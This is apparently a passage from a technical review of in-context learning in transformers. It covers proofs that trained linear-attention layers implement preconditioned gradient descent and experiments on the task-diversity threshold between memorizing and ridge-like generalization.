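With 20 examples in five dimensions, the best step size is 20/26, or 0.77. If $S/n$ were exactly the identity, a step of size 1 would recover $w$. In a finite context, $S/n$ fluctuates around the identity, and a shorter step reduces the error this causes. The layer's error is still 6/26, or 23%, of the error from always predicting zero.

With noise, the same calculation gives $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$, which adds the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, to the denominator. A noise variance of 0.25 lowers the step size from 0.769 to 0.762. The layer adjusts to the prior and the noise only through the step size, which is a single number.

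*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* solves the case where the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along direction $i$, the best layer uses a separate step size for each direction:

$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. As the context grows, $\eta_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so the matrix of step sizes approaches the inverse of the input covariance. The sum in the denominator acts as a regularizer for short contexts. For two directions with variances 4 and 1 and a context of 20 examples, the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77, and the layer recovers on average 90% of the first component of $w$ and 77% of the second.

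### Reaching the minimum

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training can find these weights even though the loss is not convex. In the simplest version of the problem, the key–query matrix is $q$ times the identity on the inputs, and $v$ is the weight that multiplies the outputs. The loss is not convex in these weights because the layer's step size is their product, $vq$.

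The loss is a parabola in the product $vq$, with its minimum at 0.77. In terms of $v$ and $q$ separately, it has a curve of minima and a flat point at $v = q = 0$ that isn't a minimum. If $v$ and $q$ start small, equal and positive, both grow until their product reaches 0.77. If they start with equal sizes and opposite signs, both shrink to zero, and training gets stuck there.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem avoids the second case by restricting the starting weights. Its conditions are:

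- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The loss is the exact average over infinitely many noiseless tasks. (Later sections cover training on a finite list.)
- The weight on the outputs starts positive, the key–query matrix starts positive semidefinite and equally large, and all other weights start at zero.
- The starting weights are not too large. With 20 examples and five uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the weight on the outputs has to start below about 0.83.

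Under these conditions, training converges to a global minimum, which is the same preconditioned gradient step as before. Ordinary random starting weights don't meet the third condition, and the paper leaves them to future work. But they may well work too, because the failure in the simple example requires an exact coincidence. They did work in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, where trained layers matched a gradient step.

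The theorem also shows that the trained layer is limited because its step sizes are fixed once training ends, even though longer contexts call for larger ones. If we train it on 20 examples in five dimensions and then give it an unlimited number at test time, it returns 0.77 times the correct answer. Its error is then 5% of what it would be if it always predicted zero. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the error from short test contexts is inversely proportional to their length, while the error from short training contexts is inversely proportional to the square of their length. Lengthening one kind of context doesn't remove the error that comes from the other being short.

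More varied training data does not solve the problem either. When the input covariance varies across training sequences, gradient flow still reaches a global minimum, but the trained layer still performs poorly when the covariance changes. The architecture causes this failure, because the layer must use the same matrix $B$ in every context.

### What the one-layer proofs imply

These theorems confirm the gradient descent account for the layer they describe. But like the single-layer experiments, they don't show that training selects gradient descent over Newton's method or ridge regression, because this layer can't implement either of those, whatever its weights.

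A further theorem by Mahankali and colleagues shows this limitation for nonlinear tasks, such as random neural networks of any depth. If neither rotating the inputs nor flipping the sign of the outputs changes the distribution of tasks, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares loss, though perhaps with a different step size. Linear regression is the wrong method for these tasks. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the layer uses it because the architecture can't exploit more complex structure in the outputs.

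The proof arguably supports the Bayesian account as much as the algorithmic one. The rewritten loss shows that training fits the layer to the posterior mean, and a gradient step is the closest approximation that the layer's architecture can express.

The best algorithm depends on the architecture. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* includes a theorem for ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. For isotropic data and with one restriction on the weights, the best matrices have the same pattern as for linear attention but a larger scale (1.21 instead of 0.77 in the case with 20 examples and five dimensions). However, the layer gives zero weight to every example whose input points away from the query, so its prediction is no longer linear in the query and doesn't correspond to a gradient step on a linear model. By the same kind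 of calculation as above, its error is 39% of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 23% for linear attention.

The regression proofs also depend on how the tokens are laid out. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* that these proofs all start with $x$ and $y$ joined in one token, and that a transformer's first layer is not guaranteed to join them. They study noiseless versions of the dynamical systems described earlier, in which every sequence has its own matrix. If each token already contains two neighbouring states, one gradient step is again optimal. The proof assumes that the possible matrices all commute and that each block of the layer's weights is a multiple of the identity.

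In this setting, the same step size also has to work for contexts of every length. For long sequences the optimal step size approaches $3/(2T)$, where $T$ is the greatest length, whereas it would be about $1/T$ if every context had that length. When each token contains a single state, Sander and colleagues find minima with a different structure, in which the heads are orthogonal to each other and the positional encoding, which marks each token's position, captures trigonometric relations in the data.

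### Several layers

With more layers, other algorithms become possible, and a proof that training chooses gradient descent would be much more informative. No such proof exists for a general linear transformer. The main results in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* get weaker as the networks get more flexible:

| Layers | What each layer can change | Result |
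|---|---|---|
| One | Anything | One preconditioned gradient step is a global minimum |
| Two | Only the targets, with symmetric matrices and isotropic data | Two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate are a global minimum |
| Any number | Only the targets | Gradient descent preconditioned with the inverse input covariance is essentially a critical point |
| Any number | Targets and inputs | A preconditioned version of GD++ is essentially a critical point |

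A critical point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. It can be a global minimum, but it can also be a poor local minimum or a saddle point such as $v = q = 0$ above.

The theorems for any number of layers also need the word "essentially" because they don't guarantee a point where the gradient is exactly zero. They consider a family of weights in which each layer's preconditioner is a multiple of the inverse covariance. The proof constructs a path within this family along which the loss falls at least as fast as it would under gradient flow. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the path must eventually reach points where the gradient is arbitrarily small. But the gradient might never be exactly zero, just as the slope of $e^{-t}$ approaches zero as $t$ grows but never reaches it.

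For three or more layers, the paper does not prove that these points are minima, let alone global ones, or that training leads to them. It proves that the loss can have several critical points, but leaves open whether the others also correspond to recognisable algorithms. The last two theorems also assume that many of the weights are zero.

Experiments partly fill the gap. The paper reports training three-layer linear transformers on five-dimensional problems with 20 examples, where the input variance ranged from 0.0625 to 1 across directions. The layers could change only the targets. Over five runs, each with a new random rotation of the inputs, the loss fell almost to zero and each layer's matrix approached a multiple of the inverse covariance. The matrices did not get closer to a multiple of the identity, which plain gradient descent would need.

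In a second experiment, with ten examples, the layers could also change the inputs. The learned matrices again matched the theory, and the preconditioners grew from the first layer to the third, as one would expect when each layer evens out the inputs for the next.

These runs show that ordinary training from random starting weights can find the predicted solution. Because the problems are noiseless, a loss near zero means the solution is close to a global minimum. But the researchers fixed the pattern of zeros in advance, so each layer could only take a preconditioned gradient step and, in the second experiment, transform the inputs. The experiments can therefore show which preconditioner training finds, but not whether an unrestricted network would learn a gradient method.

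### Teaching the steps

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that training can produce a multi-step method, but in a different setting. The network has to output the weight vector $w$ itself, and it can generate intermediate estimates before this answer, which is a simple form of chain of thought. Each estimate becomes a token in the context, which the same layer uses to compute the next estimate.

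Without intermediate estimates, the best single linear layer again takes one gradient step of size $n/(n+d+1)$. Its error is on the order of $d^2/n$, which is large when the number of examples $n$ is not much greater than the number of dimensions $d$. A layer that generates intermediate estimates can take one gradient step per generated token.

The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of $d$, because each step multiplies the remaining error by a factor below one. If the eigenvalues of $S/n$ lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and the step size is 0.8, each step leaves at most 60% of the error in $w$, and ten steps leave at most about 0.6%.

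The paper proves that gradient flow finds weights that do this. The proof divides training into two stages. In the first, the weights along different directions evolve almost independently and approach their ideal values. The remaining error in each direction is small, but the total can still be large. In the second, the weights are close enough to the solution for the loss to fall exponentially.

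As in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the starting weights have a special form. Most begin at zero, two matrices share the same eigenvectors, and one weight stays fixed throughout training. The context must also contain somewhat more examples than dimensions.

The paper proves that small errors stay under control when the trained network continues from its own intermediate estimates, even though it learned from correct ones. The network also handles inputs with a different covariance, provided that the eigenvalues stay within the range where gradient descent with its step size converges. It can also take more steps than it was trained on.

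But these intermediate estimates come from running gradient descent on every training problem, and the network is trained to reproduce each step. The theorem shows that a transformer can learn gradient descent from demonstrations and apply it to new problems, but not that it would discover gradient descent if trained only on the final answers.

The paper's theorem on looped transformers applies to training without demonstrations. Gatmiry and colleagues' error bound for such a network was larger than the error of a single step, and the new analysis gives a much smaller bound when the number of loops grows with $\log d$. In both convergence proofs, however, the researchers supply the iterative procedure, through the training data in the first and the looped architecture in the second.

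### A small network that can divide

Linear attention only multiplies and adds, which suits gradient descent. Two papers from 2026 examine small networks that can also divide, using the straight-line problem from earlier. For that problem, Hagiwara constructed a two-layer network that uses layer normalization to compute the least-squares slope $C/V$, where $C$ is the covariance of inputs and outputs and $V$ is the variance of the inputs.

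Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained ten networks of this size, each with two heads per layer and only four numbers per token. Training used 5,000 contexts of 50 examples each. The targets were the least-squares predictions, so training directly rewarded the exact solution. A penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero.

To test whether the networks divide by $V$, Hagiwara measured the number that layer normalization divides by in the second layer. In the construction this number is proportional to $V$, so its reciprocal should correlate almost perfectly with $1/V$. Across 1,000 new contexts, the correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten networks. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, and another with nearly the same accuracy had 0.10.

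The first construction is only approximate, because the query token slightly distorts the averages over the examples. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* removes this problem with a mask that leaves the query out of those averages. The errors of the trained networks were generally much lower than before, but again only two in ten had a correlation above 0.9. This time the most accurate network was one of them, with a correlation of 0.97. (It is the small network from earlier whose error was comparable to that of four gradient steps.)

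This network supports the construction, with some qualifications. Its output almost exactly matches the least-squares formula, but so would that of any accurate network. Stronger evidence is that the part of the prediction that changes with the query comes almost entirely from the query's own token, as in the construction. The other tokens contribute only a constant for each context. But this constant and the query token's output also contain terms that the construction lacks, such as $\bar y/V$ with coefficients of about $+0.72$ and $-0.72$, which cancel when the network adds them.

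The paper also compares the network with gradient descent on the slope. One step of a well-chosen size has an error of 0.043, more than 700 times the network's. Four steps match the network only with the right step size. A step size 10% smaller raises their error from 0.000061 to 0.00013, and one 10% larger raises it to 0.00031.

Hagiwara's only construction for gradient descent in this setting needs three layers for two steps, because the first layer just subtracts the means. A two-layer network built the same way could take only one step. A more compact construction could exist, so this doesn't rule out gradient descent, but it makes division the more plausible explanation for the most accurate network.

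The other networks are harder to explain. In the second set of experiments, a network with a correlation of only 0.35 had an error of 0.000095, far below that of a single gradient step. All ten networks had the same architecture and kind of training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the examples they saw. Hagiwara concludes from the first set that there may be several ways for a network of this size to solve the problem, and leaves identifying the others to future work.

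## What happens as the number of training tasks grows

In most of the experiments so far, researchers drew a new weight vector for every training sequence, so the network almost never saw the same task twice. The training tasks then covered the Gaussian they came from, and ridge regression was optimal for both the training tasks and the Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues separated the two by training on a fixed list of $M$ tasks drawn from the Gaussian. If training always produced the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks, the network would approach dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, for any $M$. It did so when $M$ was small but not when $M$ was large.

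### A fixed list, with new data every time

The problems have eight dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The main network is a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers and two attention heads per layer, and it represents each token with 128 numbers. For each training sequence, the researchers pick one of the $M$ tasks at random and generate new inputs and new noise. Tasks repeat during training but sequences don't, so the network can't lower its loss by memorizing particular examples.

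A standard run has 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. The network therefore trains on two million sequences per task when there are 64 tasks, but only about 3,900 per task when there are 32,768.

After training, the researchers measure the network's error on new sequences from the listed tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the Gaussian. They also compute the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of dMMSE and of ridge regression. This comparison can distinguish predictors that have similar overall error but err on different inputs.

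### Why dMMSE always has the lower training loss

On the listed tasks, a predictor's expected loss exceeds the minimum by its mean squared distance from dMMSE. Ridge regression's predictions differ from dMMSE's for any finite list, so its training loss is higher. The gap shrinks as the list grows. For a fixed context, dMMSE converges to ridge as $M$ goes to infinity (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*). Ridge is therefore nearly optimal for a long list, but a network can still lower its loss by specializing in the listed tasks.

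On new tasks, only ridge is optimal, because the Gaussian is now the true prior. Its advantage is not negligible even with a list of 32,768 tasks, because that many tasks are still sparse in eight dimensions. A typical weight vector has a squared length of 8, and the nearest listed task to a new one is typically at a squared distance of about 0.9. After 15 examples, the expected squared error of the ridge estimate is about 0.3. The list would need two to three million tasks for the nearest one to typically be that close.

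With 32,768 training tasks, dMMSE is still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks. If a network trained on these tasks does as well as ridge on new ones, it must be doing something other than averaging over its training tasks.

### A gradual departure and a threshold

Up to about $2^6$, or 64, training tasks, the network's error closely follows that of dMMSE. It is close to optimal on the listed tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. With more tasks, the network gradually departs from dMMSE and approaches ridge on both kinds of task, and it does so with far fewer tasks than dMMSE would need. As a result, its error on the listed tasks is now higher than the minimum.

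This could simply mean that training was too short. With more tasks, each one appears less often, so the network has less opportunity to learn it. If so, more training should move every network towards dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and 1,024, which doubles and quadruples the data for every task:

| Training tasks | Sequences per task, standard run | Standard run | With more data |
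|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,000,000 | Matches dMMSE | Closer to dMMSE |
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Between dMMSE and ridge | Closer to dMMSE, further from ridge |
| 16,384 | 7,800 | Near ridge | Further from ridge |
| 32,768 | 3,900 | Near ridge | Closer to ridge |

The effect of further training reverses at a task diversity threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above it, training on more sequences from the same finite list of tasks makes the network more like ridge, even though dMMSE has a lower loss on those sequences.

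The threshold can be found by plotting the network's distance from ridge against the number of tasks, with one curve for each amount of training data. Below the threshold, curves for more data lie higher because extra training moves the network away from ridge, while above it they lie lower. The curves cross at the threshold, where extra data makes no difference. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a cutoff for how close to ridge is close enough.

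If adding more data per task keeps moving every network below the threshold towards dMMSE and every network above it towards ridge, the gradual change between the two gets steeper. With unlimited data per task, it would become an abrupt jump, which Raventós and colleagues compare to a phase transition. The jump is an extrapolation, because the crossing shows which way the networks move only within the fourfold range of data in their main experiment.

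### Longer training

To check whether the larger batches had changed the result for some reason other than the amount of data, the researchers kept 256 sequences per step and doubled the number of steps to one million. This had nearly the same effect as doubling the batch, and the curves crossed at the same number of tasks. They also trained networks with 128, 256 and 512 sequences per step, adjusting the number of steps so that all three saw the same amount of data. The three networks behaved identically at every number of training tasks, so within this range of batch sizes, only the total number of sequences matters.

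A smaller network, with four layers and that represented each token with 64 numbers, made a longer training run practical. Its threshold was lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and its predictions were less accurate overall. Training it on eight times as much data did not move the threshold, which is good evidence that the threshold isn't an artefact of stopping training too early.

Below the threshold, a network's error on new tasks falls and then rises as the network specializes, so the best time to stop training for performance on new tasks is when this error is lowest. If longer task lists merely delayed specialization, this stopping time should also increase steadily with $M$. It initially grows roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks multiplies it by about 1.4. Beyond the threshold, this pattern no longer holds, and the error on new tasks is lowest at the end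 of the run, after 2 million steps.

These results rule out a delay that continues to follow the same power law, but not a much longer one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the time to switch from generalizing to memorizing grows superlinearly with the number of tasks. Some networks that appear to have settled on ridge might therefore still switch to memorizing if trained for long enough. Carroll and colleagues, who found a similar threshold in a two-layer network, leave this question open.

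### Between the known tasks

Averages over random new tasks could hide a dependence on how near those tasks are to the list. Raventós and colleagues therefore followed paths from one training task $w^{(i)}$ to another, $w^{(j)}$:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\|w^{(i)}\| + \|w^{(j)}\|}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\, w^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\, w^{(j)}}{\|\alpha\, w^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\, w^{(j)}\|}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

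The formula keeps the length of the weight vector at the average of the two endpoints' lengths. Without this correction, the midpoint would be shorter, because two random vectors in eight dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. A shorter weight vector produces smaller outputs, so errors in the middle of the path would be misleadingly small.

With $2^5$ training tasks, the network's error matches that of dMMSE all along the path and is well above that of ridge in the middle. With $2^{10}$, the network's error in the middle is between those of dMMSE and ridge. With $2^{15}$, just above the threshold, it matches ridge there too. With so many tasks, some third task is probably fairly near the midpoint of any two, but this doesn't explain the network's advantage over dMMSE, which has access to that third task as well.

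### A blurred memory of the list

Perhaps the network does try to memorize its tasks but can't store so many of them precisely. A blurred memory would give some probability to weight vectors near the listed ones and could therefore do better on new tasks than dMMSE does. To model this, the researchers replaced each of the $M$ points in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud of variance $\rho^2$ in every direction. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of $M$ estimates, one per task:

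$$\Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho^2} I\Big)^{-1}\Big(X^\top y + \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho^2}\, w^{(i)}\Big)$$

Each of these is a ridge estimate that shrinks towards the task $w^{(i)}$ instead of towards zero. When $\rho$ is very small, the estimate stays at the listed task regardless of the data, and the result is dMMSE again.

In the earlier example with the two tasks $1$ and $-1$ and the observation $y = 0.5$ at $x = 1$, dMMSE gives 0.96 and ridge gives 0.4. Clouds with a variance of 0.25 around each task give 0.63, which is the average of the two clouds' separate estimates, 0.75 and $-0.25$, weighted 88% and 12%.

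Raventós and colleagues chose the value of $\rho$ that minimized the blurred predictor's error on new tasks. The transformer still had a lower error with $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, so simple blurring can't explain its performance at those sizes, though it might with fewer tasks.

The comparison covers only one kind of blurring, which adds clouds around tasks that already have a variance of 1. The resulting prior has a variance of $1 + \rho^2$, which is wider than the true Gaussian. Another kind would pull the centres towards zero as the clouds grow, keeping the total variance at 1. When the clouds' own variance reaches 1, all the centres sit at zero and the predictor is exactly ridge regression. A memory that both blurs and shrinks tasks could therefore come arbitrarily close to ridge regression, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

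### Averaging the weights of two networks

The remaining check compares the weights of small networks trained on finite lists of tasks with those of networks that got a new task for every sequence. All the networks had the same starting weights, inputs and noise, and only their tasks differed. The researchers averaged the weights of the two networks in each pair and measured the averaged network's loss on the finite-list network's training tasks. If this loss is much higher than the average loss of the two original networks, a barrier separates them.

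The barrier was small for lists of about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, so training on a long list seems to lead to the same region of weights as training on unlimited tasks. This fits the finding that the predictions agree and goes further, because two networks can make similar predictions with weights that don't average well. The small barrier doesn't explain why training ends up in this region. The length of $2^{13}$ tasks is also somewhat above the small network's threshold.

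### Dimension

The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$, so one might expect the threshold to grow exponentially too. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a larger network with 12 layers, 256 numbers per token and four heads, which could match ridge regression in up to 32 dimensions. Each time they doubled $d$, they also doubled the number of examples and raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

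The threshold was about $2^{14}$ tasks for $d = 8$, $2^{15}$ for $d = 16$ and $2^{16}$ for $d = 32$, so it grew linearly with dimension. Three points, each known only to within a factor of about two, are weak evidence for a linear law. But they are far from exponential growth, which would have multiplied the threshold by a much larger factor between 16 and 32 dimensions than between 8 and 16.

The contrast with dMMSE is greatest for the longest list, of $2^{20}$ tasks. As the dimension grows, the transformer's distance from ridge on new tasks hardly changes, while dMMSE's increases considerably. dMMSE's distance increases because new tasks lie farther from the listed ones in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions, the nearest of a million listed tasks is typically at a squared distance of about 0.4 from a new task, whose squared length is about 8. In 32 dimensions, the squared distance is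 about 18 and the squared length is 32, so the nearest listed task is hardly any help.

A mathematical result partly supports this. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified model with one layer of linear attention and found a transition from memorization to generalization when the number of tasks is proportional to $d$. The support is only partial because such a layer makes predictions that are nearly linear in the outputs and can't compute dMMSE. It can adapt to its particular training tasks, but much more crudely than a full transformer can.

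### Regularization and size

Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step, lowers the threshold, so a network needs fewer training tasks before it stops memorizing them. The threshold fell consistently as the researchers increased the decay over three orders of magnitude. They suggest that ordinary training may have a similar effect, which would help networks move away from dMMSE even without weight decay. But stronger decay also made networks above the threshold match ridge less closely.

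The effect of network size is less clear. If the threshold were the point where a network runs out of room for tasks, a larger network should have a higher threshold. The researchers increased the size of each token from 128 to 1,024 numbers, and the number of heads with it, but the threshold did not move. The small network, which also had half as many layers as the main one, had a threshold about eight times lower, so depth may still matter. Raventós and colleagues conclude only that this way of enlarging the network has no effect, and they don't rule out a role for capacity in general. For a related problem with Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a network trained on more than about 250 chains could memorize only some of them.

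### What "non-Bayesian" means

The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title is a narrower claim than a refutation of the Bayesian account. In the text, a network above the threshold is "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". It departs from dMMSE but stays close to ridge, which is Bayes-optimal for the wider Gaussian.

The same team wrote in the abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression* (2023), that with enough tasks the model behaves like the Bayesian estimator whose prior is the underlying distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise call both predictors Bayesian, one with a discrete prior and the other with a continuous one. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites the result as evidence that task diversity determines which prior a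 network follows.

The experiments refute the claim that training on a set of tasks always leads to the posterior mean for those tasks. The optimality theorem still holds, but the networks above the threshold don't reach the minimum it describes, and more data doesn't bring their predictions closer to it, at least in the range tested.

The results also count against the idea that in-context learning only retrieves tasks from training. A new weight vector has zero probability under the discrete prior, just as an unfamiliar concept does in Xie and colleagues' theory. The small models in Xie and colleagues' experiments failed on such concepts, but regression networks trained on more tasks than the threshold handle new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

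A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the network has the wider prior. This describes the predictions correctly, but if we can choose between the list of training tasks and the Gaussian as the prior after seeing the results, the account can fit the results on either side of the threshold without predicting them. It needs an additional theory of which prior a network will follow and when, which is the subject of the next section.

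Behaving like ridge also doesn't show that a network has learned that tasks follow a Gaussian. For given inputs, ridge is the best predictor that is linear in the outputs whenever the tasks have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, whatever the shape of their distribution. A list of 32,768 tasks has these properties almost exactly, and its variance along any direction is typically within 1% of the true value. A network that used only the mean and variance of its training tasks would therefore behave almost exactly like ridge. Distinguishing such a network from one that has learned the Gaussian requires tasks from another distribution, such as the Laplace prior discussed later.

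### What this leaves open for the algorithmic accounts

The paper does not examine how the networks compute their predictions. Any procedure that computes or approximates ridge regression could produce the match with ridge above the threshold.

Below the threshold, networks trained on 64 tasks or fewer closely match dMMSE, which is not linear in the outputs. Gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and ridge regression are all linear in the outputs, so these networks can't be running any of them on the context alone. They must use information about their training tasks that is stored in their weights. Even with the same architecture, number of examples and training procedure, the gradient descent and Newton accounts can therefore hold only for networks trained on enough different tasks.

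The shift from dMMSE to ridge doesn't depend on attention. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) found the same shift in plain feed-forward networks, although the transformer needed somewhat fewer tasks. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found it even in models that only learn how to weight a fixed set of random features. Neither kind of model has attention layers that could carry out the steps in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, so the shift isn't evidence that a transformer uses those steps, although it might.

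## Why models leave the optimum for their training tasks

dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge regression no matter how many training tasks there are. A good explanation of why networks resemble ridge instead has to cover two cases. Raventós and colleagues' networks moved towards ridge once there were enough training tasks. With fewer tasks, many networks first come to resemble ridge and only later memorize the training tasks, a pattern called transient generalization.

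Most explanations start from the idea that ridge is simpler than dMMSE, so training reaches it sooner. They differ on what "simpler" means and on whether every network would memorize its tasks if trained long enough.

### Networks that pass through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues followed this process in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The problems had eight dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.125, and the lists held between one and 32,768 tasks. They trained each network for 150,000 steps on a total of about 154 million sequences.

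| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Predictions at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Close to dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | Close to dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | Close to dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between dMMSE and ridge |
| 512 | 34,400 | Close to ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Close to ridge |

In models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. The rise began later in models trained on more tasks.

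To see the path each network took during training, the researchers put the same task first in every list and recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences from that task at about 2,200 points. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The first direction mostly reflected overall progress. The second lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although the analysis included neither predictor.

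On this map, networks trained on very few tasks went straight to dMMSE. With more tasks, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning back, and with 362 or more they went to ridge and stayed there. The map captures only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce bent paths even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because they coincide with the lowest error on new tasks.

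### Bayes' rule applied to training

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the turn by treating training itself as Bayesian inference. The hypotheses are the two predictors, memorizing and generalizing, and the training data are the evidence. After $N$ training steps, the log odds are

$$\eta = \log\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\text{mem})}{p(\text{data}\mid\text{gen})} + \log\frac{p(\text{mem})}{p(\text{gen})}.$$

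If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the first term for an ideal learner is $N\,\Delta L(M)$. Here $\Delta L(M)$ is the generalizing predictor's average training loss minus the memorizing predictor's, and it shrinks as the list grows.

Wurgaft and colleagues adapt this to neural networks with two assumptions. The first is that a network learns less from its data than an ideal Bayesian would. In practice, the part of the loss that training can remove tends to shrink as a power law, $A/N^{\alpha}$. Its sum over training is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so they replace $N$ with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

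The second assumption is that training favours simple solutions. They give each predictor a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so they compress each predictor's code and data with four standard programs and use the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's data include the whole task list, so its $K$ grows with $M$. The log odds become

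$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\big),$$

and the predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\, f_{\text{mem}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}\, f_{\text{gen}}.$$

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler, generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. The evidence for the memorizing predictor keeps growing, while the penalty for its complexity stays the same. If $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 20, the memorizing predictor has 6% of the weight after 30,000 steps, 50% after 40,000 and 91% after 50,000.

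Only three parameters are fitted to the networks' behaviour. $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of extra data declines, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale of the evidence.

The derivation of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is loose. It divides the total fall in loss by the predictor's average loss. Taken literally, this would cancel the predictor's loss from the formula and leave no evidence for either predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues instead use the same fitted $\gamma$ for both. The formula is therefore a plausible guess about training, and its support must come from how well it fits.

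### How well the formula fits

Besides regression, Wurgaft and colleagues tested two other settings. In one, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of different balls, and the network predicts the next draw. The memorizing predictor works out which training urn the draws probably came from, while the generalizing predictor counts each kind of ball and adds one to every count.

In the other setting, classification, the context contains noisy items with labels, and the query is another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor outputs the label it learned in training, regardless of the context. The generalizing predictor copies labels from the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query.

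In each setting, they trained networks on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They repeated this with different context lengths, dimensions and network widths, which gave 72 sets of 11 training runs. For each set, they fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of list length and training time and used the rest to check the fit. The table gives averages for each setting, and its last column compares the formula's weight on the memorizing predictor with the network's measured position between the two predictors.

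| Setting | Match between predicted and actual outputs | Correlation between weight and position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Regression | 0.97 ($R^2$) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

For regression, the match between outputs is weaker evidence than it looks. Ridge and dMMSE estimate the same weight vector, so their outputs are similar on many contexts and almost any mixture of them would score well. The correlation with position is better evidence because it shows that the formula captures when a network shifts from one predictor to the other. Removing any of the three parameters also worsened the fit.

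However, the formula doesn't apply to the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. In three classification variants, it also gave too little weight to memorizing when the lists were short, so the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's program length by five. Compressed length evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a predictor easy or hard for a transformer to learn.

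### When generalization fades

The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$, which happens at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The formula predicts that the crossover time grows faster than the number of tasks, because a longer task list raises the complexity term in the numerator and lowers the loss gap in the denominator, and the exponent is greater than one. In the example above, doubling the complexity term moves the crossover from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the loss gap also halves, the crossover moves to 640,000.

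Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns. They trained models for 2 million steps on a list of 256 urns and for 10 million steps on a list of 512. The crossover time did grow faster than the length of the list, but for the two longest lists it came later than the formula predicted.

These runs also used a gradually decreasing learning rate. With a constant rate, some networks seemed to level off before they had fully turned into memorizing predictors, which contradicts the formula. In regression, a decreasing rate solved this when training began with a 500-step warm-up but not with a 5,000-step one. So the formula correctly predicts the direction of change, but it doesn't reliably predict how a much longer run would end.

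Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim refuted. In their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance (0 at the generalizing predictor, 1 at the memorizing one) rose throughout training.

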